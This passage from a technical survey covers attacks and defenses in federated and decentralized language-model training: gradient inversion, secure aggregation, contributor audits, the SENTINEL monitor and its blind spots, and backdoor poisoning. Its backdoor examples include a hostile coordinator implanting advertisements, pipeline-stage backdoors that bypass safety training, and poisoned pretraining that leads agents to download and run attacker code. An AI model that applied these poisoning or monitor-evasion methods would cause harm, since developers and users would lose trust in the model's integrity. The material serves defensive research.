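Suppose one part of a model multiplies three input values by three weights and adds up the results. If the input is (2, 0, 5) and the error signal is 0.1, the gradient for those weights is (0.2, 0, 0.5). Anyone who sees the gradient can work out the input, apart from its scale. A batch of several inputs produces a sum of such gradients, which makes the individual inputs harder to recover.

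Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from updates. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks that once recovered single samples now work on large batches and language models, and can exploit leaks that build up over many rounds.

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters. The attacker was a server that followed the rules but analyzed the gradients it received. Each gradient came from one to eight passages of 16 tokens. In some tests, the participant added random noise with standard deviation σ to every gradient value. The table shows how closely the recovered tokens matched the originals, where 100 is a perfect match.

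| Passages behind the gradient | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

An earlier attack had scored 86 to 94 without noise but zero once the gradients contained any. A project that tested its defenses only against that attack would have concluded too early that it was safe. Still, the model's accuracy in a separate fine-tuning test hardly fell until σ exceeded 0.01, so a project could add about ten times as much noise as the newer attack was tested against.

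Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, called these attacks "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They argued that the attacks work only early in training, that real participants blur the traces of any one example by training for many steps before sending anything, and that simple measures such as rounding the values defeat the attacks. Later results on language models weaken the point about rounding. Storing the gradients at 16-bit precision lowered Kalikman and colleagues' score only from 99.1 to 94.5, though coarser rounding may protect better. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports recovering up to 92.9% of the private text.

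The argument about many training steps is stronger. Kalikman and colleagues attacked single gradients, and they expect their method to fail once the number of tokens approaches the width of the model's layers. A hospital that trains on thousands of records between exchanges probably won't leak whole sentences, but it may still leak which words were common in those records.

### Secure aggregation with three contributors

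Suppose contributors A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 100, and secure aggregation should show the coordinator only their sum. *zPROBE* (2022) describes the usual method, in which each pair agrees on a random mask that one of them adds and the other subtracts:

1. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 5, and B and C on 30.
2. A sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29. B sends 7 − 20 + 30 = 17. C sends 100 − 5 − 30 = 65.
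3. The coordinator adds 29, 17 and 65. The masks cancel, leaving 111, the true total.

In a real system, each mask is a list of random numbers as long as the update, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed maximum so that a masked value looks random. If C lost its connection after step 1, the other two messages would add up to 46 instead of 11, because nothing would cancel the masks 5 and 30. To prepare for this, contributors give one another pieces of the secrets behind their masks, and enough pieces together can be used to remove the leftover masks.

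The coordinator now knows that the average is 37, but it cannot see that two of the three values were below 10 or compute the median, which is 7. The masked numbers don't help either. If B and C had agreed on 90 instead of 30, the three messages would have been 29, 77 and 5, and the contributor with the largest value would have sent the smallest number.

A coordinator that secretly controls A and B can still work out C's value by subtracting theirs from the total. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists such false identities as a weakness of the method, along with the difficulty of running it at large scale. Comparing totals from different rounds can also reveal C's value. If only A and B take part in the next round and their values stay the same, the total falls to 11, and the difference between the two totals is C's 100.

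The masks that hide an honest hospital's update also hide an attacker's. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation keeps updates confidential but does not prevent anyone from sending a malformed or hostile one. Robust rules such as Krum and the median can be run on the hidden values, but this takes a lot of computation because they have to compare and sort numbers. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that even one comparison is demanding when the computation must take the same steps whatever the values are. Projects have four main ways to reduce this conflict between privacy and robustness.

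### Proving that a hidden update is small

A contributor can prove that its update stays within a size limit without revealing the update. It first publishes a commitment, which hides the numbers but prevents the contributor from changing them later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the coordinator that those numbers are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. If the limit in the example were 10, C could not produce a valid proof for 100. C would have to send a smaller value, or the coordinator would leave out its update and get a total of 11.

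Early versions required a lot of bandwidth and computing. In *RoFL* (2021), an update of 262,000 values grew to between 51 and 75 megabytes, 48 to 72 times its normal size, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each contributor. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduced these demands considerably. For an update of about 16,000 values, a contributor computed for 15 seconds on one core of an Apple M4 chip and uploaded 660 kilobytes, roughly ten times the size of the values alone. Each additional contributor added about 15 milliseconds to the server's computing time. A simulated aggregation with 1,000 contributors took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the best earlier system with the same protections. Most of the speedup came from needing 3 exchanges of messages instead of 9 to 13, since the server has to wait for slow devices in each exchange.

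These are still tiny models, and Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from their scope. The contributor's computing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the update. At that rate, the same core would need about five hours per round for an adapter with 20 million values.

Proofs add much less overhead if several servers share the checking. Each contributor splits its update into random-looking pieces, one for each server. *PINE* (2023) reports a small overhead for updates of 10,000 values and almost none for much longer ones, compared with more than 1,500% for earlier methods. But servers that pool their pieces can read the update, and an organization that runs all the servers can hardly guarantee that the pieces will stay separate.

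Even a perfect proof of an update's size gives no more protection than clipping, so it won't stop a patient attacker. Ma and colleagues accordingly describe size limits as a first line of defense. Their privacy guarantee also assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol. A coordinator that passed on false information could obtain the key to an honest contributor's update.

### Screening small groups

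The coordinator can also add up the updates in small groups, as in bucketing, and screen only the totals. Suppose nine contributors form three groups of three. Eight of them send 5 and the ninth sends 100, so the totals are 15, 15 and 110. The coordinator can discard the third group, but doing so loses two honest updates along with the hostile one.

Smaller groups waste fewer honest updates but hide each member less. If eight members each compute a gradient from one short passage, the sum equals, apart from scale, the gradient from a batch of those eight passages. When no noise was added, Kalikman and colleagues recovered such batches with a score of 92.2, although an attacker would not know which member held which passage. Changing the groups every round can weaken privacy further, because the coordinator can subtract the totals of overlapping groups from one another.

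### Inspecting updates inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it runs and hide its data from the machine's owner. A program inside one could decrypt every update, apply any screening rule and release only the average. In principle this removes the conflict, provided everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer and the program.

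Google uses this hardware to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the process:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads them with a rule that only this program may use them.
3. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to an environment running that exact program.
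4. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases only the noisy results.

The phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, so the data no longer stay on their owners' phones. Google's researchers still call this federated learning, under a definition they proposed in 2024 that is based on participants' control over how others use their data. Outsiders can check what the server does, which they could not do with Google's older system.

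The new system was also faster. The old one took 38 days to train a Japanese model on data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones. The new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. Training an English model took three weeks, down from two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per version, people typed about as fast with the new English model as with the old one. The new model used only a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the result can reveal about one person.

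This is good evidence that protected hardware works for millions of users, but so far only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs with the same protection. They measured privacy, speed and accuracy, but not resistance to poisoning. The system can run any Python program, so Google could add a step that screens for poisoned updates.

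The hardware also leaks information. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same Google platform, which the company also uses to collect statistics on how people use generative AI. The paper considers an insider who submits false data and then watches the machines from outside. In its example, an encrypted message between two machines was 190 bytes long if the targeted person had reported an app and operating system already on the list, and 217 bytes if the combination was new. Google has fixed this by adding random padding. The researchers also propose a defense against leaks through memory use, but they list four other leaks as unsolved, including the timing of messages and the pattern of memory access. Their analysis covers counting queries, not model training, though they expect similar systems to have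 the same weaknesses.

### Clipping and noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can change the result. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one participant's data, and any set of outcomes *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Projects can clip each contribution and add random noise. The coordinator doesn't need to evaluate individual updates, so this method works with secure aggregation.

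The inequality holds for every outcome, including "the model has a backdoor". Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible and the model would show some harmful behavior with a probability of 1% if nobody attacked it. One attacker can then raise that probability by at most a factor of e, to about 2.7%. For five attackers, the factor is e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, so the limit exceeds 100% and there is no guarantee. Differential privacy therefore protects well against a lone attacker but poorly against one with many identities.

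Noise also degrades a model more when the model is large and few participants train it. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, had four participants fine-tune LLaMA-3.1-8B to answer medical questions. They clipped each update and added noise to every weight with a standard deviation of one ten-thousandth of the clipping limit. The average quality of the answers, rated from 0 to 10 by another language model, fell from 7.69 to 3.69. That noise was still too weak for a practical privacy guarantee, yet across the model's 8 billion weights it forms a vector about nine times as long as the largest permitted update. Gboard can add enough noise for real guarantees because its models are small and 6,500 phones share the noise in each round.

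### When the coordinator is hostile

Zhu and colleagues added the noise to test whether it would stop a dishonest coordinator. Secure aggregation limits what a coordinator can read, but the coordinator can still change the model after adding up the updates.

In the main experiments, the attacker ran the server but had no access to the training data. The attacker wanted the model to answer ordinary questions normally but recommend a particular business whenever a question contained a chosen phrase. Four participants fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, mental-health or legal questions. The attacker used information leaked from the participants' updates to imitate their data, and altered the model once, just before release.

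With LLaMA-3.1-8B and full fine-tuning, 95% to 100% of the triggered answers contained the advertisement. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the rate was 75% to 100%. Ordinary answers remained about as good as before, scoring 7.41 in one medical test, compared with 7.69 for the untouched model.

The leaked information mainly helped the attacker stay unnoticed. When the server used invented medical questions instead, the backdoor worked 93% of the time, but the score for ordinary answers dropped to 4.67. With public medical data, the backdoor worked only 32% of the time and the score was 5.75. Du and colleagues' argument about long local training also needs qualifying. Participants took four training steps before each exchange, and the attack worked just as well when they took eight, because the server needed only enough typical words, not exact sentences.

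Secure aggregation made almost no difference, with success rates of 98% to 100%. These tests had only four to six participants, and a sum over thousands might reveal less about their data. The success rate stayed at 95% or more even with enough added noise to ruin the model.

Two measures available to participants worked better. The malicious change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the average change between earlier rounds, so participants who kept old versions of the model could have noticed it, unless the attacker had kept the change small. Further training on a participant's own data weakened the backdoor from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100 steps of five examples each. A hospital that adapts the model to its own patients may therefore remove most of such a backdoor without knowing it was there, though this doesn't protect anyone who uses the model as delivered.

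Participants can also demand proof that the coordinator added up their updates correctly. In *zkFL* (2023), they sign commitments to their updates, and the coordinator has to prove that its total contains all of them and nothing else. Lesaignoux and colleagues extend this to screening, where the coordinator proves that it excluded updates according to a published similarity rule, without revealing whose it excluded. The rule reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average under attack, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. But their coordinator still reads every update, so the method protects the model but not the data. Zhu and colleagues consider such cryptography resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

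Covenant-72B's contributors needed no such proofs, because they computed the average themselves, but they had no similar check on the organizer's later fine-tuning.

### What a centralized developer can see

A centralized developer does not face this conflict. Its staff can read the training data, repeat any step and trace a strange result back to the text that caused it. But the people who supply the data have to hand them over and trust the company not to leak them, misuse them or tamper with the model. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, a server with direct access to the participants' data planted the same backdoor in LLaMA-3.1-8B with a 95% success rate under full fine-tuning. A dishonest employee of a centralized developer would have that access from the start, without relying on a leak.

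The better arrangement depends on whom the participants have most reason to distrust. Hospitals that trust their coordinator more than one another do better to let it read and screen the updates. If they worry more about the coordinator, they gain more from secure aggregation with proof that the total is correct. The operator of a phone keyboard has millions of unknown contributors, who have little reason to trust the operator. Protected hardware could serve both sides, but Google has demonstrated only the privacy benefit, and only for small models.

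## Checking that contributors did the work they were assigned

An organizer can screen an update to see whether it looks plausible or improves the model, but screening can't establish that the contributor trained on the assigned text and sent back the true result. A company that trains on its own machines can check this in its logs. The organizer of a decentralized run knows the starting weights, the text and the training program, so it can have another machine repeat a contributor's work and compare the results. The organizer of a federated project doesn't have the training data needed to repeat the work, so it has to rely on screening and protected hardware.

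### Four ways to check

An organizer has four main options:

- recompute every step on a second machine;
- recompute a random sample of steps;
- compare statistics of each contributor's results with those of other contributors or of earlier steps;
- admit only attested hardware, meaning trusted execution environments that can prove which program they ran.

Recomputing every step is the most thorough check, but it occupies half the machines. *SENTINEL* (Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that duplicating all the work would catch every attack it studied but cut throughput from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. Recomputing a sample takes less computation but lets some dishonest steps through. Comparing statistics takes the least, but it only reveals work that looks unusual. Attested hardware makes repetition unnecessary, but *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025)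 objects that it makes everyone depend on one manufacturer, may leak data and slows the computation.

Contributors could also attach a cryptographic proof that they ran the program correctly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

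### Why honest machines disagree

Contributors who honestly do the same work on different machines often get slightly different numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and different GPUs split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but a check that requires an exact match would flag them as cheating.

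One remedy is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that does this, but it slows training. Training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-center GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. The library worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per machine. Covenant-72B's contributors used at least eight GPUs each, so its organizer could not have used the library without modifying it.

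The other remedy is to accept small differences. Yao and colleagues measured how far honest results from four types of GPU differ at each operation, and used those measurements to set limits on the differences they would accept. In their tests, these limits never led to a dispute against an honest machine, and no deliberate tampering within them changed the model's answer. With looser limits derived from theory, up to 2.4% of attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B succeeded. These tests covered individual runs of finished models. In training, an attacker could repeat a permitted deviation over thousands of steps, and the effects might add up to a larger change.

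### Settling a dispute

If two contributors do the same work and disagree, someone has to find out who is wrong. In Arun and colleagues' system, a referee can do this with much less computing power than the training itself requires:

1. Both contributors save the state of the model at intervals and send the referee a hash of each state, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers change.
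2. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The contributors rerun only the interval before it and save states more often. They repeat this until they reach the first step on which they disagree.
3. They then send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. The referee checks that operation, recomputing it if necessary, and rejects the work of whoever got it wrong.

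With 20 saved states at each stage of the search, the contributors rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about 1% of the computing resources needed to run the model.

This procedure accepts the correct result as long as one contributor is honest, even if most are not. But if all of them collude and send the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee never checks it. The contributors should therefore be independent of one another, and preferably not rent machines in the same data center. Every task also has to go to at least two of them, so an organizer with trusted machines of its own may prefer to spot-check.

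### What random audits catch

Suppose an auditor checks each step with probability *v* and recognizes a dishonest step with probability *d* when checking it. The probability of catching at least one of *k* dishonest steps is

1 − (1 − *vd*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The table shows the result when the auditor checks 10% of steps.

| Dishonest steps | Auditor recognizes every dishonest step it checks | Auditor recognizes 90% of them |
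|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 22 | 90% | 87% |
| 44 | 99% | 98% |

Contributors must not be able to predict which steps the auditor will check. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on other people's computers, therefore selects those steps only after the contributors have committed to their results.

For Covenant-72B, checking 10% of the accepted updates would have occupied about two machines of the kind the contributors used.

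Audits deter people only if those caught cheating lose something, so many projects ask contributors for a deposit, which they forfeit if caught. If the auditor catches one cheat in ten, making cheating unprofitable on average requires a deposit of more than ten times the gain. Someone who could save $20 by skipping a task would have to deposit more than $200.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) calls this the standard condition for networks that run models for a fee. The condition assumes that cheaters keep their payment even if the auditor catches them later. The formula in *EigenAI* (2026) counts the gain only when the cheating goes undetected, so a penalty of nine times the gain is enough.

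False alarms raise the deposit needed to deter cheating. In Yao and colleagues' formula, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the probability of catching a cheat and the probability of punishing an honest contributor by mistake. If these probabilities are 10% and 1%, the deposit has to be about 11 times the gain.

Honest contributors may also leave if false alarms cost them money too often. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) examines a network that withholds workers' earnings as a deposit, which lets it check workers less often as the deposit grows. For a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day, checking between 0.008% and 0.07% of jobs deters cheating and keeps honest work worthwhile, provided that only 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm. If 1% do, no checking rate achieves both. A project that sets its rounding limits too tightly could therefore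 cause enough false alarms to drive away honest contributors.

All of these calculations require the organizer to know how much a cheater would gain. The organizer can know this for someone who skips work to save electricity. For someone who plants a backdoor, the gain is the value they place on the finished model's hidden behavior. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training, includes this value in its formula, but an organizer can only guess the amount. Yao and colleagues assume that targeted tampering is unprofitable because it costs far more than the payment for the task. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker whose reward comes from outside the project.

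### Where audits fall short

An audit of 10% of steps misses a single dishonest step nine times out of ten, which matters if one step is enough to do harm. Dao and colleagues' single-round attack suggests that one round can be enough when nothing limits the size of an update. An organizer that discovers the problem late can go back to a clean version of the model if it has kept one, but it loses the work done since.

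The 99% figure for 44 steps can also give a false sense of security, because it is the probability of catching the attacker at least once. On average, nine dishonest steps get through before the first catch, so a permanent ban would limit the damage to roughly that number. But if the attacker returns under a new name after every ban, the auditor will remove only about 4 of the 44 steps, leaving about 40 in the model. After each ban, the attacker only has to pay a new deposit and wait as long as any newcomer to gain influence, so measures against Sybil identities, such as Gauntlet's, matter here too.

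### Whether honest training wears a backdoor away

Later training on clean data can weaken an undetected backdoor. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, call this absorption and ask how far a project can rely on it. They model training as a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state.

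At each step, the model's owner picks one trainer, who is hostile with probability *p* and honest with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Planting the backdoor takes τ hostile steps. The backdoor then survives up to π honest steps in a row, and one more disables it, but any hostile step before then restores it to full strength.

The result depends heavily on what an honest step does to a half-finished backdoor. If it has no effect, planting takes an average of τ/*p* steps. If it erases all progress, the attacker needs τ hostile steps in a row, which takes an average of (1 − *p*<sup>τ</sup>)/(*qp*<sup>τ</sup>) steps. Disabling the finished backdoor takes

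(1 − *q*<sup>π+1</sup>)/(*pq*<sup>π+1</sup>)

steps on average. Suppose one trainer in ten is hostile, τ is 5 and π is 10. Planting then takes 50 steps if honest steps have no effect on an unfinished backdoor, and about 111,000 if they erase it. Disabling it takes about 22. In the long run, the backdoor works 68.6% of the time in the first case and 0.02% of the time in the second.

Seddik and colleagues then tested a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Two hostile training steps were enough to plant a backdoor that survived 27 honest steps. With these values, their formulas imply that hostile trainers could keep the backdoor working 64% to 95% of the time if they made up one in ten trainers, and 0.3% to 25% of the time if they made up one in a hundred. So absorption alone is weak protection unless attackers are rare.

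The full defense adds audits and a penalty. Each trainer has a weight that determines how often the owner picks it. Each time an audit catches the trainer, the weight falls by a fifth, so three catches cut it roughly in half. As hostile trainers get fewer turns, honest steps increasingly outnumber theirs, and in theory the attack's chance of success falls toward zero.

In the main experiment, 50 of 100 trainers were hostile and training continued for 10,000 steps. With absorption alone, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. When the owner also audited 10% of the steps and applied penalties, the success rate fell to 7.2%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy and only 2.8% more computing time. But Seddik and colleagues simulated the auditor, taking its 90% detection rate and low computing overhead from *PoTS*. A project would need an auditor that performs this well on its own model.

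Several of the assumptions would be hard to meet in a public run:

- Trainers work one after another. Covenant-72B averaged many updates in every round, so a hostile contributor accepted every time would have left no stretch of purely honest rounds. Averaging would also have diluted each hostile update, which the Markov model leaves out.
- The owner keeps the schedule secret. In a run that publishes whose updates it accepts, attackers can see how often their turn comes.
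- Nobody outside knows when training will end. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew this could poison only the last few steps, before honest training had time to remove the backdoor. Contributors need to know the learning rate to do their work, and organizers usually lower it toward the end, so a public run probably can't hide its final phase.
- The trainers stay the same. A trainer with a low weight could otherwise come back as a newcomer, unless newcomers also start with very little weight.

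If contributors know when training will end, the organizer can partly compensate by finishing the training on its own machines, as Covenant AI did with its final fine-tuning. This adds a long stretch of honestly computed steps, but it only helps against backdoors that fade with further training.

### Watching the traffic between pipeline stages

In pipeline training, false results from an early stage pass through every later one, so the damage may first appear on an honest worker's machine. Some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a random audit is likely to find them. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research designed SENTINEL to detect false results without repeating any of the work.

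Trusted programs called verifiers sit between the stages, and all results pass through them:

1. Only honest workers take part in a warm-up, which lasted 1,000 steps in the experiments. The verifiers record what normal results look like.
2. For each stage, the verifiers keep a running average *m* of the intermediate results: *m*<sub>new</sub> = 0.9 *m*<sub>old</sub> + 0.1 × (the average of the workers' current results). If a value has averaged 2.0 and the workers now send 3.0, it moves to 2.1. The error signals that travel backwards get a similar average.
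3. The verifiers measure how far each worker's results lie from the running average. They use four measures, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign.
4. They flag a worker if its distance differs from the recent median by at least *k* times the interquartile range, the span that contains the middle half of recent distances. The usual value of *k* is 1.5, but SENTINEL adjusts it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.
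5. Five violations lead to a ban, though 100 clean steps cancel one violation. A worker more than 100 times over the threshold is out immediately.

When the verifiers flag a worker, they also alert the later stages, so that these don't blame honest workers for errors they inherited.

In the first tests, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million parameters, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were hostile. SENTINEL detected at least 92% of the workers that falsified the results they passed forward. Without it, several of these attacks at least doubled the final loss, from 3.8 to between 7.7 and 11.8. SENTINEL missed every worker that reversed the signs of the backward signals, but those attacks only raised the loss to between 3.89 and 3.99.

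The table shows further tests. "Mixed" means that hostile workers used different attacks at the same time.

| Model, workers and attack | Hostile workers caught | Share of flagged workers who were hostile | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers, mixed | 92.3% | 83.7% | 3.831 |
| 0.6 billion, 256 workers, added noise | 25.6% | 100% | 3.981 |
| 1.2 billion, 64 workers, outdated results | 100% | 37.5% | 3.774 |
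| 1.2 billion, 64 workers, added noise | 0% | 0% | 3.738 |
| 4 billion, 176 workers, mixed | 68.6% | 94.9% | 3.714 |

The largest model's loss was close to the 3.668 it reached without attackers, even though nearly a third of the hostile workers went undetected. This fits the claim that workers who stay within the thresholds can do only limited damage. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a version of this claim under simplified conditions, with the remaining error proportional to the threshold. The false alarms are a greater concern, because most of the workers that SENTINEL flagged in the test with outdated results were honest.

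SENTINEL caught every attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average. Coordination helped attackers more, with false alarms rising sharply once more than 60% of the hostile workers acted together.

SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage, honest workers in the first and last stages, and verifiers that everyone can trust. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the organizer to run the verifiers, because they need no GPU and cost about $0.15 an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a worker. Contributors would then have to trust the organizer not to exclude them unfairly.

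Most importantly, the method aims to stop people from disrupting training, but a backdoor need not disrupt it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model while it was learning from conversations about finance. They divided the model into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker could not see the users' text or the model's answers, but had the original model and knew which layers the second stage contained.

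After training, the model gave safe answers to 80% of harmful requests, but to only 6% when the request contained the trigger word. The loss on test data barely differed from that of a clean run, so an organizer monitoring it would have had no reason to suspect an attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests, although the same training removed a cruder version that the attacker had inserted all at once.

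SENTINEL might well miss such a backdoor, because the altered stage has to behave almost normally on ordinary text. Recomputation has a better chance of catching it, because the attacker's changes to the weights don't follow from the training data. The attacker made these changes in ten separate steps, so an auditor who recomputed a random 10% of that stage's steps would have had a 65% chance of catching at least one.

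In the experiment, the attacker also controlled the whole stage. In Pluralis-8B, the regular averaging within each stage would have diluted one worker's changes. An organizer can therefore reduce the risk by assigning every stage to more than one contributor, even if one machine could handle it.

### Learning from strangers' answers

Reinforcement learning lets participants in a shared project divide the work differently. The model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Participants can exchange the answers as text and each train their own copy of the model, so there are no updates to screen. But an attacker can write answers that score well and contain something harmful.

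*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied GRPO, a common training method. GRPO gives answer *i* the weight (*r<sub>i</sub>* − μ)/σ, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question. If 3 of 12 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight applies to every word of an answer, so if a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, the model learns to write that sentence too.

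In most of the experiments, one of four participants was hostile and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how the honest participants' models behaved during 100 rounds, and whether two defenses helped.

| What the attacker taught | Without a defense | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | In nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
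| That 2 and 2 make 5 | In about 90% of relevant cases | Did not stop it | Did not stop it at first, but the models unlearned it after about round 50 |
| Using the attacker's code library | In more than 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Hiding the correct solutions from participants didn't help, because attackers could usually work them out. The way the project assigned questions mattered more. When everyone answered the same questions, the attack that planted a phrase failed if very few answers were hostile. When participants chose their own questions, the attacker supplied every answer to the questions it chose, so the false sum spread almost as well with a smaller share of hostile answers.

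In the token check, an honest participant runs each answer through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. The check takes little compute, but it requires everyone to have the same model. It accepted "5" as a possible answer to 2 + 2, and it gave no reason to reject long answers, because the model had generated them.

The judge was a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that checked answers for errors and irrelevant content. It accepted 3.75% of a sample of answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good honest answers. When it decided without first writing a critique, it accepted 95% of the honest answers but also 86% of those with the planted phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, was no safer and accepted 37% of the answers with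 the phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defenses. Such an attacker might write answers that manipulate the judge, which is itself a language model. The researchers suggest limiting length to address the long answers.

Blagoev and colleagues also point out that recomputation could provide a much stronger check. If all participants have the same model, publish their random seeds and make their arithmetic reproducible, anyone can regenerate an answer and compare it word for word. An answer that the attacker had edited would not match. The researchers did not build this check, and it would not work in projects where participants train different models.

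## Testing a trained model for backdoors and lost safety training

A contributor can do the assigned work correctly on text that a stranger has poisoned. Recomputing the work would then find no error even though the result is harmful, so someone also has to test the model itself. Centralized developers need these tests too, because they also train on text that strangers wrote.

### Poisoned text from the web

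Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens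 would have had to plant about 600 times as much text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is a simple behavior to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behavior. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The attacker controlled only the poisoned documents, but when the trigger appeared, the agent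 could download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

The table shows the percentage of test requests for which the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary file path containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

A success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could mean an average as low as 8% per attempt. That is still enough for an attacker, because an agent may encounter the same kind of file path many times a day. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

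The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command occasionally when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The 92.7% result required 200 times as much poisoned data, so the number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant only for simple behaviors.

The effect of model size also depends on the attack. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for an attack in which text planted in public discussions made models favor one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. That attack had no trigger, so later training could counteract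 the preference directly.

Projects that pool computers inherit the same risk from whatever text the organizer collects.

### Trying to provoke the behavior

The most direct test is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It works well for faults that ordinary requests bring out, but to find a backdoor, testers have to come across its trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers.

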